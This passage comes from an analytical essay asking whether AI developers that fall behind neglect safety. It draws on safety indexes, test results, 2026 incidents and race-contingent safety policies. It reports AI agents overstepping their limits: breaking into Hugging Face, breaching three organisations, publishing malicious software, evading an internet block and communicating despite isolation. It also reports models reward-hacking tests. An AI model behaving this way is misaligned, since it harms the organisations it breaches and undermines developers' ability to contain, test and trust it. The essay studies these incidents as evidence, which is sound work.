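| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Fifth and sixth | Behind | Chinese regulation |
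| xAI | 0.65 | Behind | Part of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Behind | Chinese regulation, open-weight models |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Behind | French, much smaller |

The three leading developers also have the three highest safety scores. If safety were unrelated to capability, this would happen by chance one time in 84. The pattern fits the idea that trailing companies neglect safety, but it fits other explanations equally well. Leading companies have more money for safety staff, and they face more questions from governments and customers because their models can do more harm. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of position from the effects of wealth, country, age and product, which all vary with it.

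The reviewers graded mainly what companies publish and how they govern themselves. eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. A small company that runs careful tests and publishes nothing would score badly.

Changes in a company's score over time are more informative, because its country and history stay the same. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both were trailing throughout, so trailing alone cannot explain why one rose and the other fell. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47, while the scores of the top three barely moved. This gives some support to the idea that trailing companies become less careful about safety, but reviewers and indicators change between editions, and a few harsher grades make a large difference at the bottom of the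 scale.

Tests of the models themselves give a less orderly ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the security company Gray Swan released in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, two other Google models performed best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in fewer than 3% of cases. Google is a leader on capability but has both the best and some of the worst results, partly because Flash is a cheaper line of models, so a developer's position in the race would be a poor guide to how safe its models are.

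Companies' openness ratings also don't match their positions in the race. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index by researchers at Stanford and other universities that measures what companies disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, IBM, which is far from the frontier, scored 95 out of 100, xAI scored 14, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta came in the middle. IBM sells to large businesses that ask where training data came from, so its openness probably has more to do with its customers than with its position in the race.

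### Accidents at the front

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than lagging developers, which suggests that falling behind is not the main cause of carelessness. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

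Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

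None of these incidents was a deliberate gamble by a company. The agents did things their developers had not authorised, and the developers had contained them too weakly. It is not known whether haste caused the weak containment. Leading developers also run the most capable agents in the largest numbers and have staff to investigate them, so they may simply have more incidents to find and report. A lagging developer might not notice a similar breach.

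Their responses do not fit a simple picture of racing either. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI later shelved a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Each decision delayed the company in a close race. But the companies acted after public incidents, when carrying on might have harmed them more, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, than a delay did.

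Meta, a laggard, also held back a model. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing then that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so he had a reason to show that companies can restrain themselves. Companies can also cite safety to explain delays they needed for other reasons, and in 2025 the press attributed Meta's postponement of its largest Llama 4 model to weak performance. Still, the Muse delay and Meta's rise in the safety index both count against the claim that trailing companies necessarily cut corners.

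These mixed results resemble those of the AI race experiment, where a player's position had little consistent effect on whether they chose the unsafe option, and the rival's last move mattered more.

### Policies that depend on rivals

AI developers have made safety commitments that depend on their competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before developing or releasing more dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

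This rule makes caution depend on rank. If "significant" means several months, the rule will seldom require a pause, because the median leader on Epoch's index stays in front for about seven weeks. At the average pace of progress, a seven-week lead is about 2 points, roughly the width of the uncertainty around a single score. Two evenly matched companies with the same rule would both continue, though each might pause if it were well ahead. According to Moran, chief executive Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic aims to make the industry better whether or not the company is winning. That aim is hard to reconcile with a policy that allows Anthropic to pause only when it leads.

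The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whether or not OpenAI is behind. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The company said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may change.

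A laggard could trigger OpenAI's clause by releasing a careless model, even if that model never threatened OpenAI's position. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the trailing team likewise does harm only by making the leader take fewer precautions. The two companies' reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one and leave the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and none can check from outside whether the others would have stopped.

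The safety index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had replaced voluntary promises with anything durable. Three of the four companies were close together at the front, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest in the worked example.

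Amodei has since called for a slower pace across the industry. He argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down unless the industry does. Among the heads of lagging developers, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, while Zuckerberg did not think a general slowdown was needed.

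### Telling a gamble from haste

The gap should affect a laggard's gamble and ordinary haste differently. For the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 1, the table shows how many percentage points a contestant adds to its chance of winning by gaining 1 unit of speed, or by switching to a method with the same average and a standard deviation of 4.

| Contestant's position | Gain from extra speed | Gain from a wider spread |
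|---|---|---|
| Level | 34.1 | 0 |
| 1 unit behind | 34.1 | 24.3 |
| 2 units behind | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| 4 units behind | 0.1 | 15.9 |

If companies cut corners to gain speed, safety work should shrink most at those nearly level with their rivals, and a company should restore it when it falls hopelessly behind or moves well ahead. If they seek variance, unusual research should be more common among companies further behind, and a trailing company should return to the standard method once it catches up. To test these predictions, an observer would have to record the gap between companies before looking at their conduct, using a measure such as Epoch's index and treating overlapping scores as a tie.

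The most direct sign of a gamble would be a company moving a large share of its research computing from its standard model to an untried design. Haste would show as a shorter time between the end of training and release, which outsiders can partly observe because developers often publish test reports and release dates. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, which would be haste without a decision to gamble.

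The size of successive improvements is weaker evidence of whether a developer is gambling. A developer that gambles should have more failures and more sudden jumps than one that uses the standard method, with a similar or lower average improvement. But companies seldom release their failures, and with nine developers each releasing a few models a year, a difference in spread would take a long time to detect.

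Companies' internal forecasts would be better evidence than any of this. Before a large training run, researchers usually estimate how well the model will do. If those estimates showed that a company chose a method with a lower expected result because it had a better chance of an exceptional one, they would be close to direct evidence of variance-seeking. Such documents may come out in the advocacy groups' lawsuit or through the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit. Both companies are among the leaders, though, and documents from Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would test the theory best.
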